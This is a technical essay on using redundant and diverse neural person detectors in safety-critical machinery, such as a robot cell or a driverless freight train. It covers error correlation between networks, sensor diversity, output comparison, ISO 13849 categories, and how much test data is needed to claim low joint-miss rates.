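In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) argue that redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with functional safety standards, which fit poorly with systems that depend on chance and on training data. How much they help depends on how the channels differ, and a supplier can change almost anything about the second detector, from the random seed used in training to the physical principle its sensor uses.

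*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarizes experiments in which diverse systems failed on demand ten to a hundred times less often, on average, than single ones. A pair reduces the failure rate of one channel by a factor of roughly 1 divided by the fraction of failures the two share, so those systems shared between 1% and 10% of their failures. The detectors that Nagao and Machida ran on a simulated road shared 36% to 77% of their errors, which makes a pair only 1.3 to 2.8 times better than one detector.

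### New weights and new layers

The easiest change is to retrain the same network from new random weights. Nearly every weight in the two trained networks will then differ, but the networks seem to learn much the same thing. Gottschalk and colleagues found that the starting weights barely affected the error correlation, and when Wu and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 from scratch, the pattern computed for the original also fooled the new network. Retraining can still prevent a shared miss in borderline cases, such as a worker who scores 0.48 in one network and 0.52 in the other.

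A network with a different architecture processes the image differently, so it might detect other details. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested this with 10,000 handwritten digits. They used two fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and three convolutional networks, which scan the image for small local patterns. Within each type, the networks differed in how many bits they used for weights or intermediate values. A pair gave an answer only when both networks output the same digit, and was otherwise undecided. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and includes images for which the two networks output different wrong digits.

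| Pair | Each network wrong | Agreed on a wrong digit | Undecided | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.73% | 1.26% |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 1.51% and 0.42% | 0.17% | 1.52% | 0.24% |
| Two convolutional | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.46% | 0.24% |

Replacing one of two fully connected networks with a convolutional one cut the share of images that both networks got wrong from 1.26% to 0.24%. Two convolutional networks did just as well, so the gain probably came from the convolutional network's higher accuracy rather than from diversity. If the mixed pair's errors had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on only 0.006% of images.

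Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, give a stronger reason to consider architecture. They drew lines across photographs and measured how often classifiers still named the object. The lines reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a common convolutional network, from 76% to 35%, and that of a vision transformer from 81% to 61%. Groups of networks with different architectures also gave more varied answers than groups trained to disagree.

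Combining small variations of one design helped very little. Rosales and colleagues automatically generated 11 variants of ResNet50 and tested all 165 possible groups of three. Averaging a group's outputs improved on its best member by less than 0.04%. On damaged images, the members' average accuracy predicted a group's benefit better than either of the two diversity measures they tried. A supplier should therefore first look for two detectors that are each good in difficult scenes, and then prefer the pair that differs more. Different architectures don't guarantee different errors, as the results for SSD and the YOLO models on the simulated road showed.

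### New photographs and labels

Training photographs act as a detector's specification, so training the second detector on a different set could cover situations that the first set leaves out. Experiments so far have been disappointing. Gottschalk and colleagues found that using separate images lowered the correlation but not the number of joint errors. Doran and Reif split 60,000 training images of digits into two halves, trained one copy of a convolutional network on each and added their outputs. The pair was wrong on 0.43% of test images, while one network trained on all 60,000 was wrong on 0.42%. Doran and Reif see this as a path forward, but combining the networks may only have recovered the accuracy lost by splitting the data.

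Both teams split an existing dataset, so the two halves probably had the same gaps. Photographs from another factory, with different workers and labellers, should differ more. If one labelling company skips people who are mostly hidden and another outlines them, only the detector trained on the first company's labels learns to ignore them. This is a good reason to expect fewer shared misses, but neither experiment tested it.

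A supplier who wants to keep training data separate may also be tempted to withhold useful photographs from one detector. Suppose that 1,000 demands in a million involve someone crouching in shadow. A network misses half of these people if its training data included no such scenes, and a tenth if it did. If only detector B gets the new photographs and the misses are independent within this group, the pair misses 50 people. If both get them, it misses 10. Even if both networks miss the same hardest tenth, the pair misses 100 people, which is also the most it could miss if only B had the photographs. An assessor who insists on separate data sets could therefore make the pair worse. Keeping some of the data separate still protects against mistakes in one collection, such as a batch of wrong labels.

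### Training against shared weaknesses

A supplier can also penalise shared errors during training. Gottschalk and colleagues found that mild penalties helped slightly, but strong ones mostly produced worse networks. Rosales and colleagues found that penalising similar answers did not make groups of ResNet50 networks more resistant to damaged images. A method that rewarded both individual and group accuracy did better on three of four kinds of damage. The same team also tried to make the networks rely on different parts of the image, but training became unstable. The only version that trained successfully reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the group trained to give different answers.

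The penalty has few shared errors to reduce, because a good detector gets most of its training photographs right. The workers both detectors miss after deployment may also look unlike anything in those photographs.

Other researchers train networks to have different adversarial weaknesses. In *DVERGE* (2020), Huanrui Yang and colleagues altered images so that one network's internal features resembled those of another class, then trained the other networks to label these images correctly. This made attacks on one small image classifier less likely to fool the others. The same approach might help against a patterned jacket, but its effect on ordinary misses would need a separate test.

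### A second viewpoint

A second camera on the other side of the cell can see a worker whom a pallet hides from the first, but the benefit depends heavily on how far apart the cameras are. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, a second camera 30 centimetres from the first corrected about a fifth of the first camera's errors, while a second model on the first camera corrected about half.

That comparison is somewhat biased against the extra cameras, because the ground-truth labels include only what the central camera could see. An offset camera is marked wrong for missing an object hidden from it, and it gets no credit for finding one hidden from the centre. Scored this way, YOLOv8n's average precision fell from 0.52 at the central camera to about 0.2 at the cameras 60 centimetres away. The opposite could happen with a worker near a robot, if the second camera saw much more of her than the first.

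A different view may also help when nothing is hidden. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that a network had failed to recognise and rotated them one degree at a time. The network recognised each one at some angle, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. Doran and Reif don't report how many other digits the network would have stopped recognising at the same rotation. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes changing the input slightly, for example by adding limited noise, and processing it again. This needs no second camera, but it can't reveal anyone the first camera can't see.

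### A second kind of sensor

Changing the sensor changes what information reaches the network. A thermal camera records heat, so a failed lamp hardly affects it, although hot castings might. Lidar times laser reflections to measure the shape of a crouching worker, whatever the colour of her overalls. Radar also works in the dark, but metal machinery reflects it too. Some depth cameras calculate distance from two ordinary pictures, so they need light and may be less independent of an ordinary camera than their name suggests. A steel pallet blocks all the optical sensors.

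Different sensors may also be necessary outdoors. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues expect aircraft to need several sensor types because no single type copes with snow, fog and heavy rain.

Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Safety Systems*, combine two kinds of sensing in a prototype cell with a robot and a lathe. Antennas track radio tags in the operators' coveralls, and a neural detector looks for the operators in camera images. The antennas can track a tagged person crouching in shadow equally well, but they can't detect a visitor without a tag. Di Paco and colleagues chose the combination to reduce common cause failures, but they haven't measured the reduction. They also expect it to reduce both misses and false alarms, which a simple rule normally can't do. Stopping when either sensor reports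 a problem adds false alarms, and waiting for both adds misses.

The case for adding a second type of sensor is stronger than the case for running two networks on similar cameras, mainly because different sensor types measure different physical properties. But learned lidar and thermal detectors can still share gaps in their training data. For example, if the same engineers recorded both data sets during the same walk through the factory, and nobody crouched, neither data set would include a crouching person.

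A single attack can also fool detectors that use different types of sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Yulong Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D-printed object that both camera-based and lidar-based detection missed. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Xingxing Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch that hid people from both visible-light and infrared detectors.

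### A channel that has learned nothing

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane, usually near the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If anything solid is inside the programmed field, the machine stops. The scanner isn't trained on photographs and doesn't need to recognise a person, so unusual clothes and postures matter much less. Its maker can state exactly what it must detect, such as a cylinder of a given thickness and darkness, and test that it does. But the scanner will miss an arm that reaches in above the beam, while a camera might see it.

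The table compares second channels by whether they would probably find a person camera A's detector missed. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above and on how the sensors work, because nobody has tested all these options together. The thermal camera is beside camera A, and the scanner is on the opposite side of the cell.

| Second channel | Crouching in shadow | Behind a pallet | Lamp has failed | Patterned jacket | Arm reaching in |
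|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, new seed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| New architecture | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| New photographs of such scenes | Likely | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly | Likely |
| Same network, camera opposite | Possibly | Likely | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Thermal camera, own network | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Possibly |
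| Laser scanner | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |

A scanner can defeat the purpose of using a neural detector, even though it looks like the best partner for a camera because each covers the other's main weakness. In the cell that Kurzidem and colleagues describe, a scanner would stop the robot for every passing driverless vehicle, however well the network told vehicles from people. A designer could suspend the scanner while a vehicle passes, but then only the network would protect a person who walked in beside the vehicle.

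The example cell has no such traffic, so a scanner would suit it well. Many scanners are rated PL d on their own, and with one of those the builder doesn't need credit for the neural channel to reach that level. The camera would add protection against people reaching in above the beam, and the builder could describe its role that way.

### Comparing the outputs

Two channels can check each other by comparing their results, which works very well for detecting hardware faults. If two computers run the same network on the same image, their outputs should match to the last bit, so any difference points to a fault. ISO 13849-1 allows a DC of up to 99% for the most thorough cross-monitoring. Doran and Reif didn't run this experiment with two identical networks because they expected it to reveal only random hardware errors such as flipped bits.

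Comparing the two networks' outputs cannot expose a worker whom both miss, because both report an empty floor. This is true even if they miss the worker for different reasons, since the comparison uses only their outputs.

Making the networks different also makes the hardware check less precise. Two correctly working networks may draw boxes of slightly different sizes, one with a score of 0.91 and the larger with a score of 0.84. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy* therefore argues that a system must compare the meaning of such outputs and allow some variation. A flipped bit that lowers a score from 0.91 to 0.80 could then go unnoticed. Timing is a smaller problem. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021), in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, suspect that even two similar networks may not finish at exactly the same time, so designers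 would have to synchronise them.

*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes a compromise in which a cheaper processor makes approximate calculations and checks the main network's predictions for large deviations. This is a sensible way to catch a failing graphics processor, but it is less promising against shared misses because lower precision doesn't add information to a network. In Doran and Reif's experiments, convolutional networks that differed only in numerical precision shared roughly half to two-thirds of their errors.

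Where the comparison is made also matters. In the cell of Di Paco and colleagues, the tag and camera data go to one decision module with two output channels, and the machines stop if those outputs differ. This comparison can reveal a broken wire, but if the module wrongly decides that everything is safe, both outputs carry the same wrong decision.

### What does a disagreement cost?

Nagao and Machida's scores can be used to calculate how often two detectors would disagree. Subtracting Cer_OD from Cov_OD gives the share of objects and false alarms on which exactly one detector was wrong. This share is about 25% for FCOS with SSD (0.9294 − 0.6780) and about 9% for YOLOv8n with YOLOv11n. The average over all 21 pairs is about 17%.

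Under the either-channel-stops rule, the robot already stops when only one detector reports a person. Treating the disagreement as a fault adds a lockout that lasts until someone inspects the system. The last column of the table assumes 50 entries a day and one comparison per entry.

| Pair | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Share of a detector's errors that comparison reveals | Lockouts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
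| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 25.1% | 64% | 13 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 16.4% | 49% | 8 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 12.2% | 28% | 6 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 8.7% | 23% | 4 |

If each inspection took five minutes, the cell would lose about an hour of production a day with FCOS and SSD, and about 20 minutes with the two YOLO detectors. A plant manager might prefer the YOLO pair for that reason, but they are wrong together twice as often. Two imperfect detectors can agree frequently because they make the same mistakes.

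These rates probably overstate the cost for a robot cell. They include badly drawn boxes and confusion between kinds of object, whereas the cell only needs to know whether somebody is in the zone. Better detectors would also disagree less. If each misses a fraction p of people and shares a fraction s of those misses, they disagree about a fraction

2 × p × (1 − s)

of the people who enter. With p at 1 in 1,000 and s at 30%, that is 1,400 in a million, or about 18 entries a year at 12,500 demands. A factory could afford to inspect all of them.

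The number of disagreements between two detectors isn't enough to work out how many people both miss. Two detectors that each miss 1 person in 1,000 and share 30% of their misses disagree on 1,400 people in a million and jointly miss 300. Two that each miss 7 in 1,000 and share 90% of their misses also disagree on 1,400, but they jointly miss 6,300.

An inspection after a disagreement also achieves less than one after a hardware failure. A technician can replace a broken camera, but restarting a network doesn't change its weights. The supplier could collect the disagreements and train on them. This should improve both detectors but may leave their joint misses almost unchanged, because a case that both miss produces no disagreement to collect.

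The designer could instead declare a fault only after five disagreements in a row. Detectors that naturally disagree on a quarter of entries would then trigger a false alarm about once every 27 working days, if successive entries were independent. A dead camera would still be found, but only after several demands, and Category 4 requires tests to find a fault by the next demand. Separate hardware tests are a better solution. Each computer could regularly process a stored image and compare the result with the exact correct output, without waiting for a person to enter.

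### Checks that don't depend on the other detector

A stored image tests the computer but not the lens or the lamps. To test those, the builder could place a target in view, such as a dummy at the edge of the monitored area, and exclude that spot from the stop rule. An upright dummy in good light would be a weak test, because its score might stay above the threshold long after the detector had started missing people in the corners. A crouching dummy dressed in grey that normally scores just above the threshold would warn earlier of dirt or failing light. It still couldn't show whether the detector would recognise a welder in a mask.

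Out-of-distribution monitors estimate whether an image is too unlike the training photographs to trust the network's output. Forsberg and colleagues propose a design for aircraft with separate monitors for unfamiliar images, temporary hardware errors and missed objects. They cite a comparison in which every uncertainty estimate tested outperformed the network's ordinary confidence score. The more cautious methods rejected more wrong answers but also more correct ones. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that actually implementing the design, including its monitors, would be extremely difficult.

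Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, measured this trade-off on 12,630 photographs of road signs. Their first network misclassified 37.5% of them. A second network assessed whether each answer was reliable and passed doubtful images to another classifier, which had been trained on such images. Another checking network and classifier followed, and the system gave no answer if none of the checking networks accepted its classifier's answer. The complete system misclassified 7.9% of the images and gave no answer on 28.0%.

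The first judge held back 85% of the first network's errors, along with 16% of its correct answers. By analogy with hardware tests, that would be a respectable diagnostic coverage of 85%, but the classifier was weak, and a good detector's few remaining errors may be harder to recognise. Gottschalk and colleagues found that confident networks nearly always failed together. In the robot cell, a crouching worker might also occupy only 2% of an otherwise ordinary picture, so a monitor that evaluates the whole image could easily fail to flag it.

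Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes a monitor that can find a mostly hidden person by detecting individual body parts, but gives no performance figures. In the robot cell, such a monitor might detect the helmet and shoe that stick out from behind a pallet, but it might also stop the robot for a helmet on a shelf. If its training photographs show few people from above, it could share the detectors' weakness.

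Tracking people over time may be the most useful addition, because a worker who crouches beside the table usually walked there first. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. At 25 frames a second, a person moves only about 6 centimetres between frames, so she cannot disappear from the middle of the zone. If a detector loses her there, the system can assume she is still present and keep the robot stopped until it sees her leave or somebody outside confirms that the cell is empty. The system then relies on recognising her as she walks in, which is easier than recognising her when she is crouching.

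It doesn't help if both detectors miss a person at the entrance, perhaps because she is wearing a patterned jacket. It also doesn't help if she was already inside when the system started, unless somebody must check the cell before every start. False detections would also be more disruptive, since a shadow mistaken for a person could keep the robot stopped until a worker reset it.

### Category 4 and the faults nobody finds

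Category 4's limits on hidden and accumulated faults are usually interpreted as applying to components that break. Under that interpretation, two cameras with good self-tests and thorough cross-monitoring could meet the limits even if their networks missed exactly the same people.

An assessor could also treat each network's inability to recognise the crouching worker as a fault. Both detectors have had this fault since installation, and no test has found it. The two faults have thus accumulated undetected, and together they disable the safety function as soon as she crouches. On this reading, the pair fails Category 4. Category 3 allows some accumulation of undetected faults, so there the assessor would have to object on the basis of common cause failure.

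The second reading stretches a standard written for hardware, but it suggests a useful comparison. If the other detector is the only check, it reveals a share 1 − s of the misses. Category 3 requires a DC of 60%, which would correspond to a shared-miss fraction of at most 40%. Category 4 requires 99%, which would correspond to at most 1%. Of Nagao and Machida's 21 pairs, only the pair FCOS and SSD would meet the Category 3 requirement, and none would come close to meeting that of Category 4.

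A laser scanner could check the networks more effectively, because it doesn't depend on what they learned. Whenever the scanner detected something solid in the zone but neither network detected a person, the system could save the images for someone to examine. Many would show a trolley or a dropped casting, and the rest would show people both networks had missed.

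## How could a low shared-miss fraction be shown, and what credit would follow?

Suppose a supplier has a record of n people whom detector A missed, and detector B found all of them. If B really misses a fraction s of the people A misses, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

If detector B finds all n people whom detector A missed, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the shared-miss fraction is below about 3/n, because a higher fraction would have less than a 5% chance of producing no shared misses. To support a claim of 2%, the supplier therefore needs about 149 misses by A, with B finding the person every time. If A misses 1 person in 1,000, that takes roughly 149,000 independent encounters, or about 12 years in the example cell, which has 12,500 entries a year.

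| Claimed upper limit | Misses needed, with none shared | Encounters at 1 miss in 1,000 | Time in one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 6,000 | 6 months |
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 2 years |
| 2% | 149 | 149,000 | 12 years |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 24 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 | 240 years |

The last row corresponds to full independence, because independent detectors with this miss rate share 0.1% of their misses. An independent pair would probably fail that test, since it would share about three of the 2,995 misses by chance.

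If B missed even one of the 149 people, the upper limit would rise to about 3.1% and the 2% claim would fail. To bring the limit back to 2%, the supplier would need 236 misses in total, with no second shared miss. That would take 87,000 more encounters, or seven more years in one cell. The supplier should decide in advance whether to allow this second attempt. Otherwise, a pair that shares exactly 2% of its misses gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

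Good pairs can also fail the test. A pair that shares 1% of its misses, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of having no shared misses among 149. Even a fully independent pair would fail about one time in seven.

### What counts as an encounter?

To record A's misses, somebody has to establish who was in the cell from a source that depends on neither detector, such as a laser scanner, a switch on the gate or a person checking the recordings. Disagreements between the detectors aren't enough, because the detectors don't disagree when both miss the same person.

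A worker who kneels for four seconds appears in 100 frames at 25 frames a second, but counts as one encounter. For cars, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that successive frames are closely related if the car has moved less than a metre, and mostly unrelated after 10 metres. The cameras over a robot cell don't move, and the same few workers clear the same jams every shift. If most of the 149 misses involve one technician at one table, they are weak evidence about anyone else.

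*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. As successful tests accumulate, it becomes more likely that the software has no faults, but also that the tests repeat one another. Nobody would believe that two neural detectors never miss the same person, so a very long run of tests without a shared miss should make an assessor look for repetition in the test scenes.

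Computing time is a much smaller problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours if each test takes 0.1 seconds. Testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. Demands on the robot cell are also fairly rare. A computer could replay 149,000 recorded entries of 0.4 seconds each in about 17 hours, so a supplier could check a retrained detector against old recordings, provided it was not trained on them. But the supplier first has to collect the recordings, for instance from a dozen similar cells over a year.

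Staged scenes can speed up part of the testing. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves someone crouching in shadow. If volunteers crouch there 299 times and at least one detector finds them every time, the joint-miss rate in that situation is below 1%. Crouching then adds at most 10 joint misses per million demands. To support a claim of 21 per million, all other situations together can add at most 11, and showing that would take about 270,000 ordinary encounters without a joint miss. Staging is therefore good for finding shared misses in situations that somebody has thought of, but it does little to rule them out elsewhere.

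### Proving low correlation takes as much data as testing the pair

The sample size is so large because the supplier is, in effect, testing the whole pair. Showing a fraction s takes about 3/s misses, and each miss takes 1/p encounters if the detector misses a fraction p of people. The total is

3/s × 1/p = 3/(s × p),

and s × p is the pair's joint-miss rate. A supplier who ignored the fraction and counted joint misses would need about 143,000 encounters without one to support the claim of 21 per million, which is almost the same number.

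Gottschalk and colleagues reach this conclusion through the error correlation. They start with a pair of networks whose joint failure rate must stay below a limit, p_tol. A direct test with no joint failures takes

−ln(α) / p_tol

trials, where α is the accepted risk of approving a bad system. At α = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3. If the networks fail independently, each one only needs a failure rate below √p_tol, which is far easier to show. For a limit of 1 in a million, the direct test takes about 3 million encounters, while separate tests take about 3,700 for each detector.

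With an error correlation of ρ, the pair's failure rate is about ρp + p². The shortcut therefore works only if ρ is about as small as p, here 0.001. When the true correlation is zero, a correlation measured on N examples has a random error of about 1/√N. Reducing this error enough to show that ρ is below √p_tol takes about

z² / p_tol

examples, where z depends on the confidence level. The published derivation gives z² as 2.7 to 13.8 for the range of α considered. Those values fit one-sided limits, whereas the two-sided limits in the formula would give 3.8 to 15.1. On either reading, the supplier needs about 3 or 4 million encounters at 95% confidence to justify skipping a test that takes 3 million. (The formula is rough when joint misses are this rare, but counting them gives the same order of magnitude.)

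The numbers for automated driving are far larger. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, a direct test takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. At the lowest labelling cost they consider, about 0.78 euros a frame, that correlation increases the total from 40 million to 29 billion euros. The lowest correlations they measured between ordinarily trained networks were more than ten times higher than 0.01.

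Separate tests of the two detectors don't avoid the problem either. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, give a conservative limit for systems whose parts have each passed their own tests without a failure. For a pair that fails only when both channels fail, the limit at 95% confidence is

3/(n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests. In the worst case, the channels fail on exactly the same demands, so testing either one amounts to testing the pair. If each detector passed 3,000 tests, the supplier could claim at most 1 joint miss in 2,000 demands, whereas multiplying the two separate limits would give 1 in a million. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 would also have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests.

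An assessor may have other grounds for confidence, such as different sensors or training data. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, work with the assessor's subjective probability that a pair is "not worse than independence". A simplified calculation shows how high that probability has to be. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, and allows for the possibility that otherwise B misses everyone A misses. The average joint-miss rate is then

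0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,

or about 101 in a million. Getting down to 21 in a million takes 98% confidence. That is a lot to ask for two networks on similar cameras, given how strongly errors were correlated in the published experiments.

### Six channels on a freight train

The strongest argument for multiplying miss rates comes from the railways. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) propose a camera-based obstacle detector for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They calculate that it could keep the rate of undetected obstacles below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3. They consider SIL 3 strict enough because freight train collisions endanger fewer people than passenger train collisions.

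Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, although the design allows two differently trained networks. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train carries three modules and brakes if they disagree, so it continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

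To look for systematic misses in a single channel, the developers would group obstacle images that the channel treats alike into classes. They would draw random pictures from a large database until every known class had appeared, as in the coupon collector's problem. They would then calculate how many more pictures they needed to draw to find another class that the channel misses, if one existed with a given frequency. If those draws revealed no such class, they would conclude that the set of classes was complete. This works only if the database is representative. If it has no pictures of track workers lying between the rails, for example, further draws can't show whether the channel misses them.

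The developers next test whether the two channels are independent. They run both channels on the same pictures, and an algorithm marks the pixels that each channel relied on. They then compare the marked pixels using a chi-squared test, a standard check for a link between two variables. If the test finds a link, the developers retrain the network or change its structure; otherwise they treat the two channels' misses as independent. Gleirscher and colleagues describe this procedure but report no results from it.

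They conclude from published reports that current channels miss at least 2% of obstacles, and use 4% as an example. A module then misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

of obstacles, and all three modules miss 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. Assuming that an obstacle or a degraded picture occurs twice a day, they get a hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times below the limit. (For one module they give 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but their own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The slip doesn't affect the final figure.)

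Nearly all of this margin depends on the channels failing independently. At two demands a day, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 1.2 missed obstacles per million. One channel alone misses 40,000 per million, so the other five can together miss at most about 1 in 33,000 of the obstacles that the first one misses. Showing this directly would take about 2.5 million encounters with obstacles, or 3,400 years for one train.

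The independence test covers only the two channels within a module. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the three modules are independent because their developers train them differently and use different image recognition software. But in experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, strong correlations remained despite separate training. If both of the other modules shared just 1% of one module's misses, the hazard rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit.

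Bad weather could also make the channels miss obstacles together. The design relies on at least one camera channel to recognise a blank or noisy picture in fog, snow or a sandstorm and stop the train. That is plausible in thick fog, but at dusk or in light drizzle the picture may pass this check while every channel misses more obstacles than usual, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

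### Why passing an independence test is not enough

The weakest step in the freight-train argument is inferring whether two channels miss the same obstacles from which pixels they rely on. One channel could recognise a car on a level crossing by its wheels and the other by its windows, and both could miss it at dusk. A sensitive test also ought to find a link between any two good detectors, even if they rarely miss the same obstacles, because both should rely mostly on the pixels where the obstacle is when they find it. Comparing the misses directly would avoid both problems.

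Even then, failing to find a link would not establish independence. A chi-squared test assumes that the channels are independent and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it, so the test is easier to pass with less data.

Suppose the robot cell's supplier records 10,000 encounters, detector A misses ten people, and the pair really shares 5% of its misses. The chance that none of the ten misses is shared is

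0.95¹⁰ = 60%.

In most such tests, the supplier would therefore find no sign of dependence, even though the pair misses 50 people in a million and an independent pair would miss one. The 3/n approach puts the burden of proof on the supplier. With ten misses and none shared, the supplier can claim only that the shared-miss fraction is below 26%, using the exact calculation.

Gleirscher and colleagues explain that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so the current European railway standards alone are not enough to certify their design. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, because it accounts for failures caused by imperfect machine learning.

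Two years later, Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, still found no railway guidance on certifying learned components. They list running dissimilar learned components in parallel as one possible safety measure. They also report that safe.trAIn, a project on driverless regional trains, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. The discussion has not settled, partly because researchers disagree about how well human drivers detect obstacles. Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

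A target of 1% would require much less testing. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the pair can meet that target even if a quarter of each channel's misses are shared. Eleven misses by one channel, none shared by the other, would support the claim that the shared fraction is at most a quarter. Collecting them would take about 275 encounters.

### Joint misses in the robot cell

In the robot cell, each channel misses 1 person in 1,000. The table shows how often both would miss the same person under four assumptions. The two measured fractions are the lowest and highest for the detectors that Nagao and Machida ran on a simulated road. Those fractions cover all detection errors, not only missed people.

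| Assumption | Joint misses per demand | Expected in 12,500 entries | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1,000 times |
| β of 2%, as for hardware | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 | 48 times |
| Shared fraction of 0.36 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 2.8 times |
| Shared fraction of 0.77 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 | 1.3 times |

The calculation for β adds a small term for independent misses that coincide to the term for common-cause misses. A measured shared-miss fraction already includes misses that coincide by chance, so multiplying it by the single-detector miss rate of 1 in 1,000 gives the whole joint miss rate.

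One detector alone would miss between 12 and 13 people in a year of 12,500 entries. Most misses would not injure anyone, since the worker may be out of the arm's reach or the arm may be moving away. Both detectors would miss the same person about once in four years at a β of 2%, and about once every three months at a shared-miss fraction of 0.36. Crafted patterns would add to these misses.

Shared fractions this high are unusual for hardware. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives beta factors of roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. It uses 20% for poorly separated components and 50% for a stressed scenario. The higher of the two measured fractions is well above that. Better detectors may share a different fraction of misses, but there is no evidence that it would be near 2%.

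### Four ways to give credit

The table compares four decisions an assessor could make about the robot cell given this uncertainty. The second and fourth use examples explained below.

| Credit decision | Joint misses assumed, per million | What the decision assumes | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit by checklist | 21 | The 2% for hardware also describes what the networks miss | 149 misses by one detector, with none shared |
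| Credit scaled to a measured fraction | 560 in the example | Future demands resemble the tested ones | Every person in a representative record, with both detectors' results |
| Credit for hardware faults only | 1,000 | A single detector's miss rate is acceptable | Each detector's own miss rate, and tests with broken hardware |
| Credit only with a different sensing principle | 50 to 500 in the examples | The sensors' blind spots rarely coincide | Staged tests in each sensor's blind spots |

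Full credit by checklist costs the supplier least, because the 65 points can come entirely from wiring, housings and other hardware measures. It could also be the most badly wrong. If the true fraction were 0.36, the pair would miss 17 times as many people as the assessor had accepted, and at 0.77 it would miss 37 times as many. A modest test could reveal an error this large, though it couldn't prove that the fraction is as low as 2%. If detector A missed ten times, a pair with a true fraction of 0.36 would show at least one shared miss 99% of the time. An assessor could reasonably ask for such a test before considering full credit.

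Scaling the credit to the measured fraction takes more work but can use imperfect results. Suppose that in 20,000 encounters detector A misses 20 people, and detector B misses seven of the same people. The measured fraction is 35%, but with so few misses its 95% upper limit is 56%. An assessor who uses that limit and accepts A's measured miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would assume 560 joint misses per million encounters, a miss rate about 1.8 times lower than that of one detector. Calculating the limit directly from the seven joint misses gives about 660 per million, because it also allows for uncertainty in A's miss rate.

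The supplier would have to repeat the measurement after retraining a detector or changing the work in the cell. The assessor should also give the credit only if either channel can stop the robot on its own. Nagao and Machida compare this kind of rule with a unanimous one, which keeps a detection only if both models make it. A plant manager might prefer the unanimous rule because it reduces needless stops, but the robot would then fail to stop for anyone either detector misses. With a shared fraction of 0.36, that is 1,640 people in a million, considerably more than with one detector.

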